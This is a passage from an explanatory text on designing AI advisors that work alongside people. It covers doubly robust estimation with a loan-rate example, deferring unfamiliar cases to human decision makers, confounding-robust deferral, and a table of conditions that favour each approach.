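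| Assumed share offered the low rate | Predicted earnings | Doubly robust estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (correct) | 6 (wrong) | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| 40% (wrong) | 10 (correct) | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| 40% (wrong) | 6 (wrong) | 6 + 2 = 8 |

One wrong model does no harm on average, and two do less harm together than either might alone. With only weighting, the wrong share would give an estimate of 5.

Double robustness differs from the worst-case robustness of the previous sections. A doubly robust estimator gives the right value for the people in the records even if the developer describes them badly, but not if future loan officers decide differently. A worst-case objective guards against future people who differ, but only those the developer has listed. The two can be combined, and Gao and colleagues note that distributionally robust weighting could be added to their objective. For shifts in the kind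 of case, their solution is to detect unfamiliar cases and send them to people.

Neither robust estimation nor routing can correct for information missing from the records. If loan officers gave low rates to applicants who seemed trustworthy in person, and the records don't include that impression, both models may be wrong in ways that no reweighting can fix. *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning* (Gao and Yin) addresses this with a marginal sensitivity model, which sets a limit on how strongly unrecorded factors could have influenced past choices. The developer has to choose that limit, much as they have to choose the ambiguity set for a robust objective.

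In tests with synthetic and real human responses, Gao and colleagues report that their system did significantly better than either people or the algorithm alone, and that sending a small share of cases to people was enough for substantial gains. The design can be used only where an AI may decide some cases on its own, which rules out many medical and legal decisions.

### Conditions that favor each approach

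| Approach | Repeated contact with the same user | Stable behavior | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning during use | Necessary | Necessary, unless change is slow | Whether the user follows each recommendation |
| Learning how users change | Useful | Unnecessary if the change follows a known pattern | Verified results from past sessions |
| Specialized advisors | Unnecessary | Necessary after training | None during use |
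| Measuring results | Unnecessary | Necessary after the trial | Correct answers in a trial |
| Routing cases | Unnecessary | Necessary after training | Outcomes of past decisions |
| Robust objective | Unnecessary | Unnecessary within the chosen set of users | None during use |

Learning during use suits a radiologist who reads dozens of scans a day with the same system, because the system can record immediately whether the radiologist followed its advice. Verified diagnoses may take months, so a system that depends on them would learn slowly even with a heavy workload. Someone choosing a mortgage makes only one or two decisions that an advisor can learn from, so a robust objective or a trial with similar people is more useful in that case.

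A developer can also use an advisor trained with a robust objective for a user's first cases and learn the user's behavior from then on, provided that this advisor sometimes gives advice the user could reasonably reject. Advisor S gives no low-confidence advice, so a developer who starts with S could also show the user a few of T's low-confidence recommendations on cases where a mistake would do little harm.
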